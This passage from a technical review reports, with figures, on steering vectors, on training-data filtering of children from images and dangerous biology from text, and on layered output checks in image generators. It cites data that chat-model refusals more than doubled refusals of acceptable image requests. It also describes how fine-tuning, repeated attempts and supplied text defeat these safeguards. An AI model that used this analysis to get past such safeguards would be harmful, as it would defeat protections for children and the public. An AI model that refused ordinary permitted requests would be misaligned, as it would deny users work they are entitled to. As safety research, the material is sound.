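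The increase in gender bias is understandable, because the labels describe the text in which a feature is active, and text about gender bias contains many biased statements. An operator could presumably reduce both scores by steering in the opposite direction, so this side effect might even be welcome, but nobody could have predicted it from the label.

The side effects on political views were less welcome. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature specifically about immigration increased it by only 3.9. The model likely learned to associate the two views, since people who write against abortion may often write against immigration too. In a limited comparison, prompts about these subjects had similar side effects, which also suggests that the link is in the model and not just in a badly chosen feature.

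A feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" did better. At a strength of 5, it lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on BBQ, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. A "political neutrality" feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which is neutral by the post's measure. Random answering would also give 50%, but the general knowledge tests make that explanation less likely.

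Some of the smaller effects may be noise. The researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, and the study's 29 features and 11 types of bias give 319 combinations, a few of which would look surprising by chance. They also steered the model while it read the question as well as while it answered, so part of the effect may come from a change in how the model interpreted the question.

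### One vector, opposite effects

Averages like these can hide large differences between individual questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each question separately. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and opinions, using vectors built with Panickssery and colleagues' method.

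Before choosing an answer, a model gives each option a score called a logit. Tan and colleagues took the difference

m = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's steerability. Suppose m is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The slope is 1.5, so steering works as intended. If another question gives 2, 0.5 and −1, its slope is −1.5 and steering backfires. The average of the two slopes is zero, and someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the vector does nothing.

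Such reversals were common. In several of the 40 sets, steering moved almost half of the questions in the wrong direction. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* later found similar results on 36 sets with Llama 2, with about a third of questions reversed overall and between 3% and 50% in individual sets.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked much better when the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A, and others when it was labelled B. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels in their examples, which should have cancelled the letters out of the vectors.

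The sets that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the behaviour or the questions about it. The vectors usually kept working when the researchers changed the surrounding prompt, but tended to transfer less well if the new prompt changed how the unsteered model behaved. This makes steering less reliable for an operator, whose users will write all kinds of prompts.

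These tests count only the model's choice between two answers, so they don't show how steering changes longer text.

### Steering against simply asking

The larger comparison by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did use longer text. They took lists of concepts from existing sparse autoencoders for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and sampled 500 concepts for each of four places in the networks. Each steering method had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model acting as judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

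score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method can't succeed by repeating the concept in every sentence and ignoring the instruction.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple difference of means, and the only steering method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning was Wu and colleagues' own. It learns a single direction from labelled examples, training it both to detect the concept and to make the model write the wanted text.

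The benchmark also tested how well each method could recognise a concept in text. The difference of means was among the best methods at this, although it was not competitive at steering. So a direction that detects a concept well in the activations can still be poor at steering the output towards it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut criticism of sparse autoencoders. They matched features to tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, whereas earlier work had mostly relied on language models to label the features. A feature that was active in most posts tagged "baseball" and in few others became a candidate for baseball. They then discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each.

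With these features, steering Gemma 2 9B came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute, but remained below prompting. Some of the earlier failure was therefore due to poorly labelled features. However, keeping only the best matches favours concepts for which the autoencoder has a good feature, and an operator who needs to control one particular concept can't switch to another with a better feature.

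Prompting is still the best method for adding a concept. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this is unsurprising, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The benchmark provides weaker evidence about suppression, because a user can try to get a model to ignore its instructions. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering withstood attacks that defeated prompts and fine-tuning. All the open models in these comparisons are small and at least two years old, so the ranking may differ for the largest current models.

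### Toxicity at equal topicality

A model can avoid toxic language by changing the subject or writing nonsense. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) therefore adjust the strength of each method until all the methods have about the same topicality, and then compare toxicity. They measure topicality as the cosine similarity between embeddings of the prompt and its continuation.

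Their own method uses an autoencoder of a different kind. An encoder e turns the model's last internal state h into a code that should contain no information about toxicity, and a decoder d rebuilds the state from the code and a label, toxic or non-toxic. To steer, the program decodes the same code with both labels and adds the difference:

h′ = h + β · [d(e(h), non-toxic) − d(e(h), toxic)]

This resembles guidance in image models. The difference depends on h, so its direction can change from one sentence to the next, unlike the fixed direction of a steering vector. With the standard code of 512 numbers, replacing h with the decoder's output made the text unusable because small copying errors built up from word to word. A code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more positions in each prompt, produced usable text and reduced toxicity, but the text was less fluent than with the formula above.

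The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, and generated 20 tokens for each. A classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, and higher perplexity usually means less fluent text.

| Method | Strength | Topicality | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
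| No steering | – | 0.387 | 0.163 | 3.44 |
| Mean matching | 1.5 | 0.358 | 0.095 | 3.74 |
| Activation addition | 1 | 0.335 | 0.076 | 4.03 |
| MiMiC | 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.078 | 3.94 |
| Autoencoder | 1 | 0.352 | 0.074 | 3.81 |
| Activation addition | 1.5 | 0.301 | 0.047 | 4.98 |
| MiMiC | 0.9 | 0.302 | 0.034 | 5.28 |
| Autoencoder | 2 | 0.303 | 0.037 | 4.77 |
| Activation addition | 2 | 0.264 | 0.029 | 6.60 |
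| MiMiC | 1.25 | 0.266 | 0.018 | 7.66 |
| Autoencoder | 3 | 0.263 | 0.018 | 6.86 |

Turner and colleagues developed activation addition. Mean matching shifts toxic states so their average equals the non-toxic average, and MiMiC also matches how the states vary.

All the methods reduce topicality and fluency as they lower toxicity. At its lowest strength in the table, activation addition cuts toxicity by about half and raises perplexity by 17%. At its highest, it cuts toxicity by 82% but nearly doubles perplexity. The autoencoder offers a somewhat better tradeoff at a topicality of about 0.30. At 0.35, the differences in toxicity among the autoencoder, MiMiC and activation addition are too small to mean much. Switching to another type of graphics processor changed 232 of 1,000 continuations from the unsteered model, so the researchers made all the runs for a table on one machine.

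The two quality measures probably exaggerate the damage. If a prompt contains insults, a polite continuation will resemble it less even when it stays on topic. The unsteered model would also assign a lower probability to polite text in places where it would have produced an insult. But other evidence suggests that steering weakens the model's representation of the topic. A classifier trained to recognise 20 topics from the unsteered states was right 52% of the time, but only 40% after activation addition.

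Toxicity and topic are hard to separate because some subjects attract more abuse than others. The topic of a prompt alone predicts whether it is toxic with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that removed all information about toxicity from a model's internal states would therefore also remove some information about the topic. Keeping insults out of the output is a less demanding goal, since a model can write politely about a subject that usually attracts abuse.

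Simai and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they could set how strongly the concept depended on something worth keeping. As the dependence rose from none to complete, the error after steering grew gradually from 0.011 to 0.206, compared with about 1.5 without steering. A moderate dependence therefore made steering only somewhat less accurate, at least in artificial data.

The toxicity comparison doesn't include a plain instruction to stay polite. Given the results of Wu and colleagues, that is the obvious baseline for any model that follows instructions.

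### What a failed vector can tell

A steering vector may have no useful effect even if the model has the concept. The model may represent the concept in a way that no single direction captures, or the examples may have produced a poor estimate of a good direction. Tan and colleagues raise both possibilities for the behaviours they couldn't steer, and suggest that some of these may be several behaviours under one name.

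The explanations predict different results in further tests.

| Test | Model lacks the concept | No single direction | Poorly estimated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the concept in a prompt | Fails | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| Nonlinear classifier on the activations | No better than chance | Better than chance | Better than chance |
| Linear classifier on the activations | No better than chance | Clearly worse than the nonlinear one | About as good as the nonlinear one |
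| More or better examples for the vector | No improvement | Little improvement | Clear improvement |
| Vector fitted directly to the wanted output | Fails | Works for some inputs | Works |

Researchers need to test the classifiers on new examples, and they should test several layers because a concept missing from one may be present in another. They also need to define "chance" carefully, because a classifier that detects toxicity with 71% accuracy may only be detecting the topic. In Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier reached 86.8% accuracy on the unsteered states, so the model apparently represents more about toxicity than the topic alone reveals.

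The simplest evidence that a model represents a concept is that a prompt can elicit it. Prompting did best in AxBench, so the Gemma models must have had usable representations of many concepts that the steering vectors failed to add. A failed prompt is weaker evidence that a concept is absent, because in the experiments with coloured shapes, steering could often produce rare concepts that prompts could not. Jørgensen and Hansen improved steering by choosing better features, which suggests that the problem was poor estimation, if that includes picking the wrong feature.

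Results in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* make it unlikely that some behaviours resist steering in Llama 2 because their vectors were estimated from too few examples. For most of the 36 datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. The 150 pairs were among the 500, which inflates the figure, and even pure noise would have given about 0.55. Still, 0.95 implies that the 150-pair vector has a similarity of roughly 0.93 to the vector that unlimited examples of the same kind would produce, so more of the same data would hardly change it.

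Different training data might help. The thesis compares seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions or worked examples. The similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but none was clearly better on average, and the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer with all of them. However, all seven versions used the same underlying questions, so a flaw in the questions could have affected every vector, much as the pairs of young women and old men distorted the age direction in image models.

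The thesis concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent these behaviours. Its best evidence is that the differences within pairs point in similar directions for behaviours that are easy to steer, but in widely scattered directions for those that aren't. This fits the conclusion, but poorly written questions could also cause the scatter.

For behaviours that are hard to steer, the activations for the two kinds of answer overlap along the steering vector, yet a trained linear classifier separates them completely. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because the classifier was scored on the same 1,000 activations it was trained on. Each activation in Llama 2 7B consists of 4,096 numbers, and with that many numbers per example, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Testing whether a better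 direction exists would require new examples.

At mild steering strengths on Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoder reduced toxicity barely more than a fixed vector did, even though it can use a different direction for every state. This suggests that a single direction captures much of the concept of toxicity.

A vector can also fail because of where the program applies it. Simai and colleagues steer only the final state before the model chooses a word, because later layers can partly undo an earlier change by drawing on unsteered parts of the text. A well-estimated vector might therefore have no visible effect even when the model represents the concept well, and applying the same vector at a later layer would be an easy first check.

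## Filtering children from images and dangerous biology from text

Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning an unwanted concept, whereas steering and most fine-tuning methods start with a model that has already learned it. Two studies from 2025 tested filtering and got very different results.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) removed pictures of children from the training data of image models, but the models could still draw children after a handful of attempts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of language models. Those models lacked that knowledge, and the safeguard withstood much more retraining than earlier ones had.

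### Why the filter removed children

Image models can combine things that appear only separately in their training data. A model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult sexual content might therefore produce child sexual abuse material, even if it was trained on none. For this reason, the child safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend removing children from any training set that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. According to Creţu and colleagues, nobody had yet tested whether removing children achieves its purpose.

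A developer could also remove people altogether. OpenAI did this for GLIDE, an early image model, which then couldn't draw people. But few users want an image generator with that limitation. Removing only sexual content would limit the model less, but such content is hard to define and therefore hard to detect. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children, whom they define as people under 18, including those who are drawn or only partly visible.

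For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers tested the filter with a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. The filter removes images of children but leaves images of adults with glasses, so the model has to combine what it has learned about glasses with whatever it can still learn about children. The researchers chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and how old the person seems. The substitute is still much simpler than the real material, since it mostly involves clothed people with visible faces, and the researchers acknowledge that models may not produce the two equally well.

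### Finding the children

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children. The table shows the methods that found the most children in a hand-labelled sample of about 10,000 pictures of people.

| Information used | Pictures of children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

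The method in the last row flags a picture if a vision model detects a child in it or if the caption contains one of 556 words for children. It also matches these words inside longer ones. Since "brat" is on the list, for example, it flags every caption with the word "celebration".

The researchers used this method on CC3M, a collection of about 2.3 million captioned web images. They estimate that around 7% of these images show children, but the filter removed 27.2% of the collection, so about three quarters of the removed images had no child in them. The filter still missed at least 9,800 images of children.

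They also filtered LAION-Face, a collection from which they had downloaded 34 million pictures with human faces. The most accurate method for this collection would have taken an estimated 11,920 days, because it relied on commercial services that process pictures slowly. They instead used the same method as for CC3M, which found only 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face and left about 519,000 pictures of children. Even at a detection rate of 94%, a developer with billions of images would still have millions of pictures of children.

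### How many attempts it takes

For each collection, Creţu and colleagues trained one model on all the pictures and another on only those left after filtering, keeping everything else the same. They then recruited 1,135 people online to judge whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses. An attempt counted as a success if the person judging it was at least slightly confident that the picture showed one.

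If r is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, then 1 − r is the chance that it fails, and n independent attempts all fail with a probability of (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability r = 0.25, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94.4%. A filter that stops three out of four attempts therefore delays a persistent user by only a few minutes.

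To have a 95% chance of success with the filtered models, a user needed 12 attempts with the CC3M model and 9 with the LAION-Face model. This implies that 22% to 24% of single attempts succeeded with the first model and 28% to 31% with the second. This estimate assumes that attempts are independent, so a user who learns from failures may need fewer.

If each attempt has a small probability r of succeeding, a user needs about 3/r attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, that is about 3,000 attempts. Generating a picture takes seconds, so 3,000 attempts might take less than a day. Filtering would have to make success extremely rare to stop someone who is willing to wait.

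Creţu and colleagues say the lower number for LAION-Face confirms that filtering protects less when the dataset is larger. They may well be right, but the filter also missed twice as large a share of the children in LAION-Face as in the smaller dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to size.

Filtering made the children look older. Raters put their average age at 7.6 years for the unfiltered CC3M model and 15.0 for the filtered one, and at 7.4 and 15.4 for the LAION-Face models. After the researchers adjusted for the pictures' style and quality, the gap was still more than six years for every prompting method they tried on the filtered models. This is probably because detectors miss teenagers more often than small children, so the children left after filtering are older.

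A 15-year-old is still a child by the study's definition and under US law, so pictures of people who look that age still count as failures. The older appearance does make the count less certain, because raters can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Some of the pictures they counted may show people whom others would consider young adults.

### Training the concept back in

The numbers above apply to people who can only prompt a model. Someone with the weights can also train it further. After brief fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children, the filtered LAION-Face model needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one, and the filtered CC3M model needed only one more. The children in the filtered models' images still looked about three years older than those in the unfiltered models' images. In a smaller test, filtering made no significant difference to methods that adapt a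 model to one person's likeness.

A better detector wouldn't have solved this. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared after the model was trained. Neither the name nor 20 descriptions produced a picture of it. After brief fine-tuning, the model drew Sprigatito with glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got 85.

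Only one of the researchers judged these pictures, but the difference between 0 and 87 is too large for that to matter much. A Pokémon that resembles a cat is also easier for a model to learn than something entirely new. The same could be said of children, though, since a model that can draw adults has already learned most of what it needs to draw a child.

The researchers conclude that child filtering offers limited protection for models that a company keeps on its own servers and none for models with public weights. The claim about public weights is slightly too strong, because the difference in age partly survived fine-tuning, but the remaining effect is too small for anyone publishing a model to rely on.

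### Playgrounds and mothers

Children appear in pictures with many other things, so filtering out those pictures also removes playgrounds, mothers and birthday parties. To see how this affected the models, Creţu and colleagues asked each one for 50 pictures of a playground, a mother and a woman.

For LAION-Face, raters were less confident that the filtered model's playground images showed playgrounds, with the average rating falling by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. The filtered CC3M model showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the results differ because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces at playgrounds are mostly children's. More than half of CC3M's pictures have no people in them, so many pictures of empty playgrounds would have remained after filtering.

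Mothers looked 12.5 years older in images from the filtered CC3M model and 8.8 years older in images from the filtered LAION-Face model. Young mothers often appear in photographs with their children, so the filter probably removed many pictures of them. The LAION-Face model also became more likely to produce paintings or dolls instead of photographs when asked for mothers and women. However, the filtered CC3M model was better at producing an adult woman when asked for a mother, perhaps because fewer training pictures included a child.

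Some of this collateral damage might come from the many pictures that the filter removed by mistake, so the researchers trained two more models using detectors with fewer false alarms. For LAION-Face, the share of pictures without children that were flagged fell from 18.1% to 7.8%. Mothers were then no longer significantly older, and women no longer looked more like paintings, but playgrounds were still much harder to generate. For CC3M, mothers remained about 13 years older, and the new filter also damaged playgrounds, which the first filter had not affected. Reducing false alarms evidently isn't enough when children are part of what the model learns about a playground.

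A standard image-quality score, which compares generated pictures with real ones across thousands of subjects, did not reflect nearly all of this damage. It changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons. A developer who checks a filtered model only with such an average score could easily overlook a damaged concept.

### Removing dangerous biology from text

O'Brien and colleagues filtered text in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to discard. Since about 92% of documents never reached the classifier, it took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

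Their strictest filter skips the second stage and discards every document with at least two listed terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents for the main part of training and 9.4% of those for the final part, where the data contain more science. A milder version used the classifier only in the final part, where it removed 5.0%. Both versions discard a lot of harmless biology to avoid missing anything dangerous.

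The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original questions, while random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

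On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also answered fewer ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly than the unfiltered model, but a fine-tuning method called circuit breaking lowered scores on those questions slightly more than filtering did. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous text and keep them unchanged on harmless text.

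Filtering did not noticeably lower scores in 53 subjects outside the filtered area, from law to philosophy, or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. But these scores are averages over broad subjects, like the image score that didn't reflect the problem with playgrounds. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

### Retraining and reading

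Filtering held up better than earlier safeguards when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. The earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far sooner, while the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back in the filtered models either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it.

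This resistance has limits. The 300 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a large amount. Someone who can run 10,000 steps can usually run more. The researchers expect the shortage of good material to be a bigger obstacle, because creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. They haven't tested how much of that material an attacker would need.

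An attack that directly altered the filtered models' internal activations was also surprisingly effective at raising their scores on multiple-choice questions. It failed when the models couldn't compare the options, so it may have improved their guessing more than their knowledge.

The filter's main weakness is that a model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. They had learned to read and reason from other text and could apply those skills to a subject on which they had little training. A model that can search the web might find such text by itself, though its user could probably find it too.

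Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped when the models were given dangerous text, because circuit breaking made them bad at using the text even when it contained the answer. But no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers to include errors and added them to the final part of training. The false papers didn't clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. They may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

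### Why the results differ

A model has to learn far more to understand dangerous biology than to draw a child. Children share most of their appearance with adults, so the model only has to learn how they differ, and every picture of a child helps with that. Facts about viruses are more independent, so the model has to learn most of them separately. This would explain why brief fine-tuning restored the ability to draw children, while 10,000 steps didn't restore the knowledge of biology.

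The filters also differed in strictness. After filtering, pictures of children still made up about 0.6% of the training images in CC3M and 2% of those in LAION-Face. In the experiments with coloured shapes, models became much worse at drawing a concept only when it appeared in fewer than about 1% of the pictures, so it isn't surprising that prompts still worked. With no pictures of the Pokémon in the training data, prompts failed completely, as they nearly did for the biology questions, but fine-tuning still succeeded. Strictness can therefore explain why prompts worked better for children than for biology, but not why the models responded differently to fine-tuning.

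Part of the contrast comes from how the two studies measured success. The image study counts the attempts needed to get one correct picture, while the biology study averages accuracy over hundreds of questions. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time. By the formula above, it has a 96% chance of answering at least one of eleven questions correctly, but its score on the test would be no better than chance.

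It makes sense to measure image and text filtering differently. Someone who wants a particular picture can look at twelve and pick the right one, but someone who asks a dangerous question twelve times and gets twelve different answers usually can't tell which is correct without already knowing the subject. Filtering therefore protects better against misuse that needs reliable information than against misuse where a single lucky result is enough.

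O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar distinction for text. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Two other teams had removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these teams and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

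By this reasoning, drawing children is more like being rude than knowing virology, because it requires no rare or precise information. This is a hypothesis, since the two studies used different kinds of model, filter and test, and neither compared a broad concept with detailed knowledge in the same model.

This explanation also fits the language models' main weakness. When a user supplies a missing fact, the model combines it with its general ability to read, much as an image model combines the concepts of children and glasses. Filtering can remove one of the parts, but it can't stop the model from using that part once someone supplies it.

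### Correcting the balance

Filters can also change how often a model draws things that nobody meant to remove. OpenAI filtered sexual and violent pictures from DALL-E 2's training data. *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) reports that the filter removed more pictures of women than of men, so a model trained on the remaining pictures drew women less often.

OpenAI corrected this by reweighting, which makes some of the remaining pictures count more in training. The weight depends on how much more common a type of picture was before filtering:

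weight = share before filtering / share after filtering

If a filter removes 20 pictures of women and 5 of men from a collection with 100 of each, women make up 80 of the remaining 175 pictures, or 46%. Giving pictures of women a weight of 0.50 / 0.457 ≈ 1.09 and pictures of men a weight of 0.50 / 0.543 ≈ 0.92 makes each group account for half of the training again. In practice, a classifier learns to tell the filtered collection from the original one, and its output gives an estimate of each picture's weight, so nobody has to sort the pictures into groups.

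Reweighting might have helped with some of the side effects of removing children. If a few young mothers remained in the data, giving them more weight would make the mothers in the model's images younger. But reweighting can only amplify what the filter kept. If the filter removed nearly every playground picture with a face in it, the few that remain would need enormous weights, and the model might copy them. Reweighting can also work against the filter, because it gives the most weight to the pictures that most resemble the discarded ones, including any pictures of children that the detector missed.

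### Does steering need the discarded data?

Schramowski and colleagues have another objection to complete filtering. SLD relies on what the model has learned, so they assume that removing every inappropriate image would make it harder to steer the model away from related content. They suggest more balanced training data instead, but expect that to take a lot of manual work.

Their own results with Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out sexual images, are a partial test. The table shows the share of pictures the classifiers flagged. In the two I2P rows, SLD was at its maximum setting.

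| Test | Version 1.4 | Version 1.4 with SLD | Version 2.0 | Version 2.0 with SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual prompts | 35% | 6% | 29% | 5% |
| I2P, all prompts | 39% | 9% | 40% | 10% |
| Nudity by nationality | 36% | 9% | 12% | 6% |

For sexual prompts, filtering alone cut the share of flagged pictures by only about a sixth, while steering with SLD cut it by more than four fifths in both versions. If filtering had removed knowledge that SLD relies on, SLD should have worked less well on the filtered version 2.0.

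The combination had the lowest share for sexual prompts, but the difference between 5% and 6% means little, because the classifiers' false alarms could account for most of both figures. The nationality test gives better evidence. With 5,000 pictures for each version, a drop from 9% to 6% is unlikely to be chance. In this test, however, SLD removed a smaller proportion of the nudity from version 2.0, half instead of three quarters. This might reflect the problem that Schramowski and colleagues feared, or the remaining pictures might have been harder cases or classifier mistakes.

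Across all the prompts, the combination did slightly worse than SLD on version 1.4. Most of the categories, such as hate and violence, have little to do with sex, so filtering out sexual images would not be expected to improve results for them. With SLD, 15% of version 2.0's pictures for hate prompts were flagged, compared with 9% of version 1.4's. The two versions also differ in their text encoders and in the rest of their training data, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with filtering.

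These results show that steering can still work after heavy filtering, but they don't refute the objection, which is about filtering that removes everything. Version 2.0 still generated sexual content, so it must have kept some representation of it. Its text encoder was also trained on unfiltered data. The encoder can't generate images, but it can still place words such as "nudity" near related words that the image network responds to.

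Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, argue for keeping such knowledge more broadly. They steered several existing image models away from inappropriate content and found that the models' own representations of that content helped suppress it. This shows that the knowledge can be useful, but not that a model needs it, because a model that had never learned the content would have much less to suppress.

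Circuit breaking made the filtered language models more resistant to some attacks, even though they had learned little about dangerous biology. They evidently still represented enough of the subject for this further training to have an effect. But circuit breaking uses examples of dangerous text from outside the model, while SLD has only the model's own representation.

If filtering were complete, the objection would hardly matter. SLD would have nothing to subtract, but the model also wouldn't draw nudity unless someone trained it to. The objection matters more when the filter is almost complete. Creţu and colleagues' filter discards every picture whose caption contains a listed word, so the remaining pictures of children all have captions without those words. A model trained on such data could learn to draw a concept while connecting it only weakly to its name, as Stable Diffusion did with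 watermarks. Steering by name would then fail on the content that the filter had missed. Creţu and colleagues didn't try steering their filtered models, so it isn't known how much of the signal would survive through the text encoder, which they left unfiltered.

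## Checking outputs in deployed image generators

Steering, fine-tuning and data filtering all fail sometimes, and even a low failure rate produces many harmful pictures on a busy service. At SLD's maximum setting, the classifiers still flagged 9% of images, though false alarms may explain much of that. If the true rate were 9%, a million risky prompts would produce 90,000 harmful pictures. Operators who can't accept this have to check each picture before the user sees it.

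An output checker examines the finished picture, so it can catch content that came from a harmless-looking prompt or that the generator doesn't associate with any name. But the checker also makes mistakes, and how much protection it adds depends largely on whether it misses the same pictures the other safeguards missed.

### What steering leaves for the checker

If steering leaves a share r of N risky prompts with a harmful result, and the checker catches a share c of those pictures, the number that reaches users is

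N · r · (1 − c)

If a generator produces harmful images for 9% of a million prompts and the checker catches 95% of them, 4,500 harmful images get through (1,000,000 × 0.09 × 0.05). If the checker catches only 70%, 27,000 get through, six times as many.

The catch rate in the formula is the rate for harmful pictures that the model still produces despite steering. A developer who measured a 95% catch rate on ordinary harmful pictures can't assume the same rate for these. Steering works best on content that the model strongly connects with the concept's name, which is probably also the content a classifier recognises most easily. The remaining pictures are therefore likely to include a larger share of unusual cases.

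Shared training data makes this worse. If the generator and the checker both learned from captioned web pictures, content that captions rarely describe may be hard for both. Sharing an encoder links their errors even more closely. Suppose the generator encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder and the checker encodes pictures with CLIP's image encoder. CLIP learned both together by matching pictures to captions. If it never learned to connect some kind of violent picture with the word "violence", subtracting that word may not remove the violence, and the checker may miss it for the same reason.

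This overlap alone can cancel the benefit of steering, but it can't increase the number of harmful images that users see. Without SLD, the classifiers flagged 39% of images, which would be 390,000 harmful images from a million prompts. A checker that catches 95% of them misses 19,500. In the worst case, steering removes only images that the checker would have caught anyway, so all 19,500 remain among the 90,000 harmful images left after steering. The checker then catches 78% of those 90,000, and users see as many harmful images as they would without steering.

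The rate would fall to 70% only if steering also turned some pictures that the checker would have caught into harmful ones that it misses, for instance by covering part of a body. Users would then see 27,000 harmful pictures with steering, compared with 19,500 without it. A developer should therefore test the checker on the steered model's output.

### The layers in ChatGPT's image generator

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards around the image generator that the company added to ChatGPT in March 2025. This generator isn't a diffusion model, but the same kinds of check would work with one. They act at three points:

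1. The chat model, which talks to the user, can refuse to start the image generator.
2. If it does start the generator, text and image classifiers examine the request and can block it.
3. After generation, classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's content rules examine the picture and can withhold it.

OpenAI tested the system with and without the chat model's refusals. The other two checks were active in both cases, and OpenAI doesn't give separate figures for them here.

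| Test prompts | Rule-breaking output, no chat refusals | Rule-breaking output, with chat refusals | Acceptable requests refused, no chat refusals | Acceptable requests refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Written automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Chat refusals removed about a third of the remaining failures on the outside testers' prompts, but they more than doubled the share of acceptable requests that the system refused. On the real-world prompts, refusals had little effect on either figure. OpenAI chose those prompts from several safety categories, so 7% is presumably not the share of all ChatGPT pictures that break the rules.

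OpenAI's April 2026 *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 evaluates the prompt check and the picture check separately. The company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, had an automated grader judge each result ten times, and measured how many of the rule-breaking pictures each check would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws.

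| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
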